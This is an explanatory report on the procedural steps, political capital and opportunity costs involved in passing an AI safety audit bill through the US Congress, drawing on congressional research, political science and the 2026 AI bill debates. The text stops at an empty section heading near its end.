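# Passing a new AI safety law through the US Congress: political capital, opportunity cost and feasibility

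## How does a bill pass both houses of Congress?

An AI safety bill is a proposed law that would place binding duties on AI developers to prevent severe harm. It might require them to test their models, submit to outside audits or report dangerous incidents to the government. Such a bill becomes federal law only after it has passed both the House of Representatives, whose 435 members serve two-year terms, and the Senate, whose 100 members serve six-year terms. Members of both parties have backed AI safety bills. Passing one would take time and favours that they could use for other laws. How much it takes depends a good deal on procedure, because at almost every step somebody can stop a bill, often without anyone outside Congress noticing.

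Suppose a representative wants independent auditors to examine every frontier AI model. Frontier models are the most capable ones, which several bills define as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The representative's bill would require each developer to hire an outside auditor every year, send the findings to a federal office and pay a fine if it ignored them. The usual route for a bill starts in the House. *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), from Congress's nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, points out that many bills take a different route. Some become law as a few pages inside a larger bill that Congress cannot safely let fail.

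### Introduction and referral

Only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, and nobody can stop a member from doing so. Lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel help draft the text, and the sponsor asks colleagues to cosponsor it. The sponsor then files the bill electronically or drops it into the hopper, a wooden box on the House floor. If the audit bill has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and its supporters have to start again.

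The Speaker, who leads the House, then refers the bill to the committee with jurisdiction, or authority, over its subject. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the House*, the House parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official, in practice makes this choice on the Speaker's behalf, using the subjects that House rules assign to each committee. The audit bill would most likely go to Energy and Commerce, which covers consumer protection. A law firm's note, DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), calls Energy and Commerce the committee of jurisdiction for various AI matters.

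A bill that touches several subjects goes to several committees, because a House rule requires the Speaker to give every committee with jurisdiction over a provision a chance to consider it, as far as is feasible. The Congressional Research Service uses roads as an example. The Transportation Committee handles their construction, Appropriations the yearly money, Ways and Means the use of general revenue, and Energy and Commerce the safety of the vehicles. The audit bill could also go to several committees. If it included grants for research on testing methods, the Science Committee could claim jurisdiction over them. A tax on developers to pay for the federal office would bring in Ways and Means, which handles revenue.

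The Speaker names one of these committees as primary. Each receives the whole bill but may act only on its own part. Once the primary committee has finished, the Speaker usually gives the others a deadline, after which they lose the bill even if they haven't acted. The Speaker rarely sets a deadline for the primary committee, so Energy and Commerce could keep the audit bill until the Congress ended.

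Sponsors draft bills with committee referrals in mind. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. The sponsors split it into separate bills. The Science Committee approved eleven of them in July, while the safety rules went to Energy and Commerce as the FRONTIER Act. By mid-September none of these bills had reached the House floor.

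Committees guard their jurisdiction. The Congressional Research Service's *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* quotes one House chairman as saying, "Nobody in this institution gives up jurisdiction they believe is rightfully theirs." This is partly because a referral sets a precedent. Even a mistaken referral, if nobody corrects it, gives the committee a claim on later bills of the same type. Because AI is a new subject, committees have good reason to fight over the early referrals.

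### Hearing and markup

The chair of Energy and Commerce, who always comes from the majority party, now decides whether the committee takes up the audit bill. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, and a chair who dislikes the bill can ignore it without holding a vote or explaining why. This is the most common way to stop a bill.

If the chair is interested, the committee may hold a hearing. Officials, companies and researchers submit written testimony and speak briefly, and members question them. A hearing helps publicize a bill, but a bill can advance without one. The decisive step is the markup, the meeting at which the committee amends the bill and votes on it. The chair also picks the starting text for the markup, which may be a new draft instead of the sponsor's version. Members can propose anything from a changed word to a complete replacement. The full committee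 then decides by majority vote whether to report the bill, meaning to recommend it to the House.

Markups are usually public, and the committee's written report lists the recorded votes. But committees seldom hold a markup unless the chair expects to win, so an open defeat at this stage is unusual. Opposition tends to have its effect earlier, by preventing a markup or by forcing changes to the bill's text.

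Amendments can change a bill substantially. For example, a member might propose barring states from imposing their own audit rules, which would be preemption (federal law overriding state law). A federal law can set a maximum, which bars stricter state laws, or a minimum, which allows them. The Great American AI Act draft would have blocked, for three years, state laws on how companies develop AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Unions, consumer advocates and a House Democratic commission opposed the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Accepting a preemption amendment might help the audit bill's sponsor get it through markup but lose the bill many of its supporters.

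### The House floor

A reported bill goes onto a calendar, a list of bills the House could take up. The majority party's leaders choose which ones reach the floor, and they can leave the audit bill on the list indefinitely, again without a vote. Floor time, the hours a chamber has for debating and voting, is scarce.

The House considers most bills under a fast procedure called suspension of the rules. The procedure limits debate to 40 minutes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2025), and allows no floor amendments. Passage requires a two-thirds majority, so if all 435 members vote, the sponsor needs 290 votes and 146 opponents can defeat the motion. The Speaker decides who may make the motion. The Speaker may also schedule a defeated bill again, as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Practice* shows with an example from 2002. Suspension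 would suit the audit bill if both parties supported it, because nobody could rewrite the text on the floor.

The other route is through the Rules Committee, where the majority party holds nine seats and the minority four, and which generally acts for the majority's leaders. The committee writes a special rule for the bill, setting the length of debate and the amendments members may offer. The House votes on that rule first, then debates the bill and votes on the permitted amendments. The minority party usually gets a last motion to send the bill back to committee. Final passage takes a simple majority, which is 218 votes if every member votes. Opponents usually have to vote publicly at this stage, because the electronic voting system records each member's vote, although the House settles some questions by voice.

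### The Senate

The House then sends the bill to the Senate, where referral works differently. The Senate normally picks a single committee, the one with jurisdiction over the subject that "predominates" in the text. That is usually the subject that takes up the most space (Oleszek 2021, *Committee Jurisdiction and Referral in the Senate*). Since the audit bill consists mostly of duties on companies, it would probably go to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. But a bill that contains any revenue provision, however short, goes to the Finance Committee. So the small tax that only added a committee in the House could take the bill away from Senate Commerce altogether.

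Like the chair in the House, the Senate Commerce chair can stop a bill by not acting on it. If the committee does report the bill, the quickest way to pass it is by unanimous consent. The majority leader asks the Senate to take up or pass the bill, and it does so unless a senator objects.

Senators rarely need to object in person, because they can place a hold. This is a notice to their party leader, often a letter, that they oppose bringing a bill to the floor. The Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* describes holds as an informal practice that the majority leader may ignore. Leaders mostly honour them, because a senator whose hold is ignored can use up days of floor time. Senators use some holds to try to kill a bill and others to start a negotiation. For example, a senator who wanted the audit bill to exempt small developers might lift a hold in return for that change.

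On paper, senators must disclose their holds. A 2007 law required them to do so within six session days of an objection made on their behalf, but pairs of senators could avoid the deadline by taking turns. In 2011 the Senate voted 92 to 4 for a stricter order, which requires a senator who gives the leader written notice of a hold to publish that notice within two session days. Senator Charles Grassley, who wrote the order with Senator Ron Wyden, reminded colleagues in the Congressional Record (2019) that they may withhold consent but have "absolutely no right to do so in secret."

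In practice many holds stay secret. The Congressional Research Service could not say whether the disclosure order covers a phone call to the leader's office. Musgrave (2022), in *No Secret Holds Barred*, searched 14 years of the public record and found 150 holds in total, where earlier research suggested hundreds in every two-year Congress. Some of that earlier research relied on the private papers of two past Republican leaders, so nobody knows the present number, but the gap is probably too wide to mean only that senators now place fewer holds. In 2012 Paul Manafort, then working for Ukraine's government, persuaded senators to place secret holds on a resolution calling for the release of Yulia Tymoshenko, the country's imprisoned former prime minister. The holds came to light five years later, and court filings named only one of the senators. The resolution still passed eventually. An AI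 company could likewise ask senators to place secret holds on a bill requiring audits.

If the hold stands, the majority leader can make a motion to proceed to the bill. Opponents can filibuster that motion because Senate rules set no time limit on debate for most questions. To end debate, sixteen senators must sign a cloture motion. The Senate votes on it two session days later, and if 60 senators agree, at most 30 more hours of consideration follow. The leader may have to go through this once to take up the audit bill and again to finish it. After that, the bill needs only a simple majority to pass.

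Forty-one senators can block a bill that the other 59 want, and none of them has to make a speech. "Today, a senator can simply object," according to *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026). Cloture votes are public, but the threat of a filibuster can stop or change a bill without one. A leader who expects a filibuster may never call the bill up, or the sponsors may accept changes they dislike to avoid one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* (2017). The Democrats who take over the Senate in January 2027 will be four votes short of 60, so the audit bill will need Republican votes unless they change or abolish the filibuster. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, has said that they will "discuss, at great length" whether to do so, Jewish Insider's *Schumer handily defeats Van Hollen in Senate majority leader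 race* (2026) reported.

### One text, then the president

Both chambers have to pass identical text. Usually the second chamber accepts the first one's version unchanged. But if the Senate has exempted small developers from the audit bill, the House must accept the exemption or send back a counter-offer, and the two may trade versions several times. They can also appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates a compromise. Neither chamber can amend that compromise, and it may need another round of cloture in the Senate. Either chamber can block the bill without a vote by never taking up the other's version.

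The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. A veto sends the bill back to the chamber where it began. Congress can override it only with two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. This rarely happens, so sponsors usually have to find out what the president will accept long before this point. If the president does nothing, the bill becomes law without a signature, unless Congress has adjourned in a way that prevents the bill's return, in which case it fails. Donald Trump holds the veto until January 2029.

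### What is new about an AI safety bill

Much of the law that technology companies face takes effect after something has gone wrong, when a regulator fines a company or an injured person sues. An AI safety bill imposes duties before then. The FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*), would make developers publish information about their models, write plans for managing catastrophic risks and report incidents. The largest developers would also face continuing outside assessment. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, approvingly describes the bill's standard as "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". A company could break such a law without having hurt anyone. Its supporters therefore have to win votes by pointing to a disaster that has not happened,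 while companies can already estimate what compliance would cost. Bills that fund AI research or teach AI in schools impose no such duties, so they are not safety bills in this sense.

Drug and aircraft makers already have safety duties that apply before any harm occurs, and the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Aviation Administration have enforced them for decades. Congress has not chosen a regulator for frontier AI. In June 2026 the Obernolte–Trahan draft gave the job of certifying auditors to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department. By July the FRONTIER Act had moved licensing to a new under secretary in the same department, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter by amuse on X. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government itself to review the most advanced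 models instead. The sponsor of an audit bill therefore has to settle who would enforce it. Neither chamber has a standing committee for AI, so the sponsor also has to compete for the attention of committee chairs responsible for other subjects.

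## What is political capital, and what does one bill use up?

Political capital is the limited goodwill, attention and bargaining power that a politician can use to win others' support. Politicians and journalists would say that a sponsor spends some of it by asking a committee chair to mark up an AI safety bill, since the chair could give that time to another member's bill. Political scientists disagree about whether influence is used up in this way. They have also studied presidents far more than members of Congress, so their findings need some adapting before they apply to a senator sponsoring an AI safety bill.

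### From persuasion to a shrinking balance

In *Presidential Power* (1960), the political scientist Richard Neustadt argued that presidents seldom succeed by giving orders, because they share power with members of Congress and officials who have their own jobs to protect. A president therefore has to convince them that what the White House wants is "what they ought to do for their sake and on their authority" (quoted in *Neustadt Presidential Power*, a reader's notes on the book). Neustadt traced the president's bargaining power to the favours that come with the office, a professional reputation in Washington and prestige with the public. None of these has to shrink with use, and a president who bargains well may end up with a better reputation.

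Paul Light, another political scientist, added the idea that political capital declines during a president's term. He measured it largely by the party's seats in Congress, public approval and the margin of victory, and the first two usually fall during a term. Lyndon Johnson worried about this in office, saying, "Every day I lose a little more political capital." *The President's Legislative Agenda* (Pfiffner, 1988) reports Light's findings on presidents' proposals between 1960 and 1980. Of the proposals sent to Congress between January and March of a president's first year, 72 percent eventually became law, compared with 39 percent of those sent in the next three months and 25 percent of those sent between July and September.

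Light's percentages fit the theory, but they would probably look much the same even if it were wrong, because presidents tend to send their most popular and best-prepared proposals first, and early proposals have more time to pass. Light also noticed that presidents lose influence over time but get better at dealing with Congress.

The more recent paper *Getting it, Spending it, Losing it* describes political capital as finite and subject to depreciation, though leaders lose it at different speeds. A closely related paper, *One is, after all, finite* (2013), ends with politicians who regained theirs. If capital declines whether or not politicians use it, they gain little by saving it. The opportunity cost of backing an AI safety bill is then whatever else they could have done in the same months.

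### Can a president move Congress?

Edwards (2020), in *The Potential for Presidential Leadership*, an essay for incoming White House staff, argues that only a small minority of members in each chamber are open to a president's appeal. By the time a president asks for a vote, most members have made up their minds based on ideology, party, earlier commitments and their constituents' interests.

The best evidence for this view comes from presidents who succeeded and then failed. Johnson passed the Great Society programmes through large liberal majorities in 1965 and 1966. Democrats then lost 47 House seats and four Senate seats in the midterm elections, and legislating became much harder, although Johnson knew Congress as well as ever. Franklin Roosevelt hardly had to persuade anyone in 1933, when the House passed a banking bill after 38 minutes of debate with only one copy of the text in the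 chamber. By 1937, despite his large re-election victory, his coalition was falling apart. Edwards concludes that effective presidents recognize openings and use them quickly, but rarely create them.

Pfiffner accepts much of this but still thinks skill matters. Counts of floor votes miss some of the ways a president affects legislators, and a clumsy president can lose support that a competent one would have kept. In 1977 Jimmy Carter tried to cut several water projects from the budget without consulting some of the members whose districts would lose them. The Senate attached the projects to an economic bill that Carter wanted, and Carter lost the fight. Frank Moore, who handled relations with Congress for Carter, believed that members sometimes voted against the White House "just out of damn spite". Edwards would reply that no member votes against his own interests out of spite, and a single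 episode cannot prove either side right.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a few votes can decide a Senate bill. If 57 senators support an AI safety bill, the three or four who remain open to persuasion decide whether it passes. If 45 do, no amount of presidential attention is likely to help. In *Presidential Approval and Legislative Success*, a study of House votes between 1989 and 2000, Canes-Wrone and de Marchi found that a president's ability to turn approval into votes also depends on how complex the issue is and how much the public notices it. Waterman (2024), in *The Initiator or Responder in Chief*, writes that persuasion is far harder now than in the 1960s and that presidents increasingly act without it.

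Even Edwards uses the term political capital, writing that Ronald Reagan's advisers knew in 1981 that they lacked the capital for a broad programme, so they concentrated on taxes, spending and defence and kept divisive social issues off the agenda. Under Carter, by contrast, eight major proposals were at one point before the House Rules Committee at once, and Moore recalled, "We overloaded the circuits and blew a fuse." People who advise politicians to choose one priority often cite this comparison, but Pfiffner points out that Johnson succeeded with a crowded agenda. Carter also conceded in his memoirs that spacing out the bills would have accomplished no more, "and perhaps less", though relations with Congress would have been smoother.

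### Does winning use capital up or build it?

In February 2013, the journalist Michael Hirsh criticized the concept of political capital as "so poorly defined that presidents and pundits often get it wrong", according to the extract in Political Wire's *There's No Such Thing as Political Capital* (2013). He argued that politicians cannot know what they can do until they try, because moods shift suddenly and interests realign. He also borrowed a maxim from the congressional scholar Norman Ornstein, "Winning wins", meaning that one success makes the next one easier.

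Three years earlier, a few days after Barack Obama signed the health care law, Talking Points Memo's *Non-Linear* (2010) had made the same claim more bluntly: "Big fights and wins don't deplete political capital; they create it." A win can create political capital, because lawmakers like to join a winning side and a leader who delivers a hard vote looks worth following. But it can also energize opponents and tire the lawmakers who won, so the claim fails as a general rule.

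Neither of Hirsh's examples, gun control and immigration, produced a law. Gun control had leapt up the agenda after a gunman killed 20 children at a school in Newtown, Connecticut, in December 2012. Hot Air's *How Newtown Wrecked Obama's Second Term* (2013) blames the order in which Democrats took up the two issues. They moved on guns first because they expected the public's shock to fade, but the Senate spent months on a bill that shrank to background checks, and a Republican filibuster defeated it in April. By then, on this account, the White House had antagonized the conservatives it needed to stay out of the immigration fight.

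The Senate still passed an immigration bill in June 2013, by 68 votes to 32, so the gun fight is not a clear case of opportunity cost. The immigration bill died in the House, where Republican leaders never brought it to the floor. The gun fight may have hardened some House Republicans against it, but many opposed the bill on its merits and would have done so even if it had come first.

Hirsh was right that political capital is hard to measure. In 2004 George W. Bush said that he had earned political capital and would spend it. History News Network's *5th-year blues bedevil Bush* quotes Edwards as noting that Bush had combined a very narrow re-election with a very large agenda. Bush's main proposal, a change to Social Security, failed. If observers can tell how much capital a politician had only by seeing whether the bill passed, the concept can't explain why it passed or failed. It becomes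 useful when it refers to things that people can count beforehand, such as seats, committed votes, staff hours and days on the floor.

### What a senator or a chair can spend

Comparing political capital to a bank account is partly accurate, but only in Washington, according to The Hill's *Whole Hog Politics*, which says a president has the most leverage over their own party's members of Congress just after an election. The comparison also suits senators, who deal with the same colleagues for years and remember who helped them.

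Political favours are often traded less explicitly than the word "spend" implies. Henry Hall Wilson, who lobbied Congress for Johnson, said he never swapped a vote for a construction project, because everyone would then have wanted the same deal. According to research that Pfiffner describes, the White House staff of the 1960s spent most of their time keeping friendly members informed, and used invitations more to reward supporters than to recruit new ones. A senator builds goodwill similarly, by attending colleagues' hearings and voting for their amendments when doing so carries little political risk. A colleague may return the favour later, but nobody can force them to.

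Cosponsoring a bill uses almost no political capital. A staff member tells the sponsor's office to add the senator's name, and the senator may never mention the bill again. A cosponsor hasn't promised to vote for the bill on the floor or to help it get there. A senator uses up favours by asking the majority leader for floor days, pressing a chair to hold a markup, or giving up a provision in another bill in return for a colleague's vote. An audit bill with 30 cosponsors and nobody willing to do those things is in a weaker position than one with five cosponsors, if one of them is the committee's chair and badly wants the bill to pass.

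A committee chair can do more for a bill but also risks more. If the chair of Energy and Commerce takes up AI audits, the committee may have to put off privacy, spectrum or drug pricing, and members who wanted those bills will notice. The chair uses up more political capital if their own party is divided, because they must then ask reluctant members to vote on a subject few constituents have raised.

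A legislator's time is more like a bank balance than their goodwill is. Goodwill may grow with use, but an afternoon in committee or a week on the Senate floor can be used only once.

### The price in Senate floor time

If the Senate majority leader calls up the audit bill and opponents use every delay the cloture rules allow, the leader may need cloture on the motion to proceed, then on a substitute (a complete replacement text that carries the deals made since committee), and then on the bill itself. Each round brings the usual two-day wait and up to 30 more hours.

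The calculation below assumes that the Senate sits for eight hours each session day and votes an hour after it convenes. It also assumes that the sponsors win all three votes, the opponents use all 30 hours each time, and the leader files each motion only after the previous stage has ended. Each 30-hour period therefore spreads over four session days.

| Stage | Leader files cloture | Senate votes on cloture | 30 hours end |
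|---|---|---|---|
| Motion to proceed | Day 1 | Day 3 | Day 6 |
| Substitute text | Day 6 | Day 8 | Day 11 |
| The bill | Day 11 | Day 13 | Day 16 |

The total is 16 session days, including 90 hours of debate after cloture. The Senate often works a four-day week, so the bill would occupy it for about four weeks. If the Senate meets on 180 days in a year, counting short formal sittings, the bill would take nearly 9 percent of those days.

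The leader can save one day by filing the last two motions together on Day 6. If the opponents lose the votes and then give up their debate time, the whole process takes five days. The Senate can also do other business during the waiting periods if nobody objects, and if the leader files on a Thursday, part of the wait falls on the weekend. If the House amends the text and sends it back, another cloture round could add five or six session days in the Senate.

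The 2009 health care bill provides a rough check. Senate Democrats needed four cloture votes, one more than in the table, because the leader added a late package of amendments to the substitute. They won the first vote on November 21 and passed the bill on December 24, after the Senate met for 25 days in a row.

A majority leader could use the 90 hours in the table for judicial nominees instead. Since 2019 the Senate has allowed only two hours of debate after cloture on each nominee for a federal district court, so 90 hours would cover 45 of them. Leaders rarely spend that much floor time on an ordinary bill.

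### Health care and climate in 2009 and 2010

The best-known argument about opportunity cost in Congress is that health care crowded out climate legislation in Obama's first two years. In June 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 to pass the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The Senate turned to health care that autumn, and health care reform became law in March 2010. In July 2010 Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, abandoned the climate effort, and the Waxman-Markey bill never reached a Senate floor vote.

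The case for opportunity cost rests mainly on timing. Senate Democrats had a working 60 votes only from late September 2009, when a temporary replacement took Edward Kennedy's seat, until early February 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown took it. Health care took up most of that period and most of the White House's attention. Moderate Democrats who had just cast one risky vote did not want to cast another. House Democrats who had backed the climate bill still had to defend their votes in the 2010 election, even though the bill never became law.

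The evidence better supports the rival explanation, that the climate bill never had the votes. In April 2009, months before health care reached the floor, the Senate voted 67 to 31, with many Democrats in the majority, against letting a cap-and-trade bill use the budget procedure that avoids a filibuster. The sponsors would therefore have needed 60 votes while part of their own party was uneasy. In June 2010 six Democrats joined the Republicans in a failed attempt to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from regulating greenhouse gases. The attempt got 47 votes, more than enough to sustain a filibuster. Several of the doubters came from states that produced coal or oil, and their reasons would have been the same if Obama had never proposed a health care law.

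After health care, Congress still passed the Dodd-Frank law, a long and contested rewrite of financial regulation, which won final Senate approval in July 2010 with three Republican votes. This supports the view that winning builds political capital, or at least doesn't exhaust it. But Dodd-Frank had one big advantage over the climate bill, because the financial crisis was recent and voters were angry with banks.

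Competition for the agenda did some harm to the climate bill. Lindsey Graham, the one Republican senator then negotiating it, walked away in April 2010 after Democratic leaders talked of taking up immigration first. But health care had already passed by then, and his departure lost the bill a vote or two when it needed many more. The political scientists James Curry and Frances Lee have found that majority parties fail to pass many of their priorities in any Congress, so a failure that follows a success is weak evidence that the success caused it.

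The health care bill probably took away the climate bill's best chance of passing, though that chance was poor. For an AI safety bill, the order in which Congress takes up legislation would matter most if the safety bill had roughly 55 to 60 likely Senate votes. A bill with far fewer would lose little by waiting, and its supporters would do better to look for votes than to object to the schedule.

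### What a new subject adds

A new subject takes more effort at every stage because people must learn it first. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a group that lobbied Congress for AI safety legislation, estimated how much time a congressional aide has for one AI proposal. An aide who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy has 500 hours for each. If each area has 20 topics, AI gets 25 hours, and if there are 25 competing AI proposals, one of them, such as mandatory audits, gets one hour a year. Interruptions might cut that to 20 or 30 minutes. The inputs are guesses, but even with five times as long, an aide who has never studied AI could not evaluate a long safety bill.

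Samuel Hammond works at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative staff in AI policy. He told Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that aides often have no instruction beyond "Hey, my boss wants to do something on AI." Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give it technical advice, and closed it in the 1990s. The office wrote about 750 reports in 23 years and cost $22 million a year at the end. A science team at the Government Accountability Office took over part of that work in 2019 and has grown from 49 staff to more than 100. Companies fill much of the remaining gap with briefings. An aide who learns what a frontier model is from a company that sells one will probably also learn the company's objections to audits.

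However, better staffing might not bring more new laws. Light found in *Domestic Policy Making* that presidents' domestic proposals became fewer and less novel over forty years, while the White House gained staff and capacity. Expertise makes a new bill easier to write, but someone still has to prefer it to a safer, familiar one.

Defining terms also uses up political capital. When Congress regulates cars or drugs, its lawyers can borrow terms that judges have interpreted for decades. Courts have no comparable record on "frontier model" or on how much risk counts as catastrophic. Each unsettled term gives opponents a respectable reason to ask for another hearing and makes it easier for supportive members to make mistakes in public. A threshold of computing operations is precise, but changes in training methods could make it obsolete. The Center for AI Policy's model bill was meant to address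 this by creating an office to rewrite the thresholds as the technology changed. But members who distrust regulators would then have to decide how far the office may extend its own authority.

An AI safety bill would lack the built-in support that some other bills have. Defense contractors and military bases give members of Congress from most states a reason to pass the yearly defense bill, and pilots' unions and airlines care about the budget of the Federal Aviation Administration. No established agency has a large staff whose jobs depend on an AI safety law, and the people it would protect from an accident can't know who they are before it happens. The lack of support would still matter after the bill passed, because Congress would have to fund the new office every year, and companies that opposed the law could come back to argue for a smaller budget.

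A new issue also has an advantage, because fewer members have taken a position they would be embarrassed to abandon. Campaigners can lose this advantage quickly. In online discussion of Green-Lowe's essays, one commenter argued that safety advocates had damaged their standing with Republicans by working through the Biden administration, whose executive order on AI Donald Trump later repealed. Green-Lowe largely agreed, adding that the order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly. But he thought Republican opposition was weak and reversible, and reported that Republican staff in 2025 were waiting for the White House to state its position. His remedy was to endorse only bills with cosponsors from both parties.

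### Research or lobbying?

Campaign groups also face an opportunity cost, since money and staff used to study policy cannot also be used to promote it in Congress. In 2025 Green-Lowe published a series of essays arguing that AI safety donors were funding too much research and too little advocacy. He used the websites of relevant organizations to count the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one. He left out government employees, most professors and technical safety researchers, and his own staff of ten.

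The argument from these figures is that policy research helps only through the people who present it to lawmakers. A first surveyor greatly helps a crew of 1,000 builders, but a crew of two would do better if both built. Similarly, Green-Lowe thought Congress already had more good proposals than advocates could explain to it, so another added little. He wanted donors to double or triple the budgets of existing advocacy groups, pay recruiters to find experienced lobbyists and commit funding for several years. He acknowledged that he had an interest in the outcome, since most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund the Center for AI Policy and he expected its staff to need new jobs.

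The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because it does not show what one more advocate would achieve, which is what a donor needs to know. Advocates also cannot win support for a bill whose basic design is still in dispute. In 2021 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, saw no consensus even on whether hastening AI was good or bad, though by 2023 he tentatively favoured some policies. Green-Lowe replied that outside audits and whistleblower protection were already safe bets, and that doubts about which version was best were no reason to pass nothing. His argument is more convincing for audits than for the details of a licensing system, where a mistake would be hard to undo.

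Other critics questioned the trade itself. One argued that few people are good at both technical safety research and lobbying, so moving staff between them may gain little. The same critic argued that companies would readily adopt safety methods that were cheap enough. Green-Lowe replied that he did not object to technical research and wanted to move money out of policy research. Another critic, skeptical of advocacy in general, thought it tends to make people reason worse and that involving the public would simplify the debate.

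The objection about timing bears most directly on political capital. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned that a failed attempt can organize the opposition and persuade other lawmakers that the case was weak. Green-Lowe did not think delay would help. He counted 299 federal lobbyists employed by Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, and argued that at least one of them would notice a safety bill whenever it appeared. He also argued that advocates learn by practice. Both points are fair, but neither resolves Leicht's worry about the damage from losing a public vote. A group can spend years meeting staff and recruiting cosponsors before it asks a leader to force that vote.

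A later post, *Stop donating to AI safety research*, renewed the argument and counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Open Philanthropy, by then renamed Coefficient Giving, had made from its AI fund in 2025. A commenter listed several more, including grants to the Center for a New American Security and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The author conceded that searching for the word "policy" had been a crude method, but explained that the count was meant to capture groups that can lobby freely. US tax law limits how much lobbying a 501(c)(3) charity may do, and puts far looser limits on a 501(c)(4) advocacy group. The author believed the extra grants had all gone to charities.

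## How often do bills become law, and where do they stop?

Most bills stop in committee, where a chair can ignore them. Of the 19,306 measures introduced in the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), committees reported about 1,600 (8 percent), and 274 became law (1.4 percent). The counts of measures introduced and reported are sums of the yearly totals in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The National Archives lists 34 laws from the first year and, in *118th Congress*, 240 from the second.

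Some bills become law without a committee reporting them. In 2023 the Speaker referred a bill raising the federal debt ceiling to 14 committees. None reported it, and it became law five days after its introduction. The Treasury was about to run out of money to pay what the government owed, and few bills have a deadline like that.

Congress also passes a large share of its laws near the end of its two-year term. According to Roll Call's *Lawmaking lows?* (2024), the 118th Congress had produced 106 laws by October 23, 2024. President Biden signed at least 145 more on or after November 25, when that Congress had less than six weeks left. A bill that has not moved by the election may still pass in the lame-duck session, the weeks before the new Congress meets.

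### Why 1.4 percent is a poor forecast

The 19,306 measures include 2,752 resolutions that cannot become law, such as those that honour a sports team or set one chamber's own rules. Without them, 274 of 16,554 bills and joint resolutions became law, or 1.7 percent. The 16,554 total is still too large, because sponsors often introduce the same bill in both chambers and each version counts, although at most one normally becomes law.

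The larger problem is messaging bills, which members introduce to state a position and rarely expect to pass. A senator can introduce a bill to abolish an unpopular agency, announce it the same afternoon and campaign on it, even if no committee ever looks at it. Introducing a bill takes almost no effort, and the average House member sponsored nearly 23 in the 118th Congress.

Sponsors do not label messaging bills, so nobody knows exactly how many there are. The estimated passage rate for other bills depends heavily on the number assumed. If half of the 16,554 bills were messaging bills, 3.3 percent of the rest became law, and if nine in ten were, about 17 percent did.

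Counting every law equally overstates the chances of a bill that regulates an industry. At least 44 of the 274 laws named a post office, and another made the bald eagle the national bird. Bills like these have no organized opponents. Congress also passes many bills inside larger ones, and the Archives counts each larger bill as a single law.

A sponsor's position matters too. Sam Graves, the Republican chair of the House Transportation Committee, sponsored 17 bills in the 118th Congress. Eight passed the House and four (24%) became law on their own. As chair, he controlled the committee's agenda, and one of his bills renewed the Federal Aviation Administration's authority, which Congress has to do every few years. A sponsor of an AI safety bill who chairs no committee has neither advantage.

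Congress passes far fewer bills than it once did. According to Roll Call, which used data from the Brookings Institution, the average fell from about 828 per two-year Congress in the 1950s to 355 across the five full Congresses before the 118th. Bills also grew longer over that period, enough that the total number of pages enacted rose.

### Bills that party leaders want

A serious bill is better compared with the measures that a majority party's leaders say they want to pass. *One Obstacle among Many* (Curry and Lee, 2022) lists 284 such priorities from the 18 Congresses between 1985 and 2020. They come from the bill numbers that leaders reserve for favoured legislation, such as H.R. 1 and S. 1, and from the speeches about their plans that leaders usually give at the start of each Congress.

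Curry and Lee then traced what happened to each priority, mostly through reporting in *CQ Magazine* and the *CQ Almanac*, which cover Congress in detail. They sorted the outcomes into three groups. In some cases, the majority got most of what it wanted in a new law. In others, it got a law but had to give up important parts, as when Republicans passed a farm bill in 2018 without the new work requirements for food aid they had sought. In the rest, Congress passed no new law on the subject.

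| Outcome for the majority party | One party controls both chambers and the presidency (69 priorities) | Divided government (215 priorities) |
|---|---|---|
| Most of what it wanted | 35% | 15% |
| Some of what it wanted | 22% | 34% |
| No new law | 43% | 51% |

The gap in outright failure, 43 percent versus 51 percent, is not statistically significant, but the other two gaps are. Divided government seems to affect what a law contains more than whether one passes, because each party controls something the other needs and so has a reason to bargain. Past experience therefore suggests that, under divided government, a compromise AI bill would be more likely to pass than one that either party would have written alone.

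Unified control has often disappointed the party that won it. At the end of 2024, Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024) described the next Congress as a test for Speaker Mike Johnson, who would have to show that split control, not Republican infighting, had caused the low output. Republicans then held the House, the Senate and the White House, and by the end of August 2026 they had enacted about 100 laws, according to the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the first year and its *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) for the next eight months. The divided 118th Congress had enacted a similar number by October 2024. The number of laws is a crude measure, since one large tax law can matter more than dozens of small ones, but it doesn't suggest that unified control sped up lawmaking.

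### What stopped the leaders' priorities

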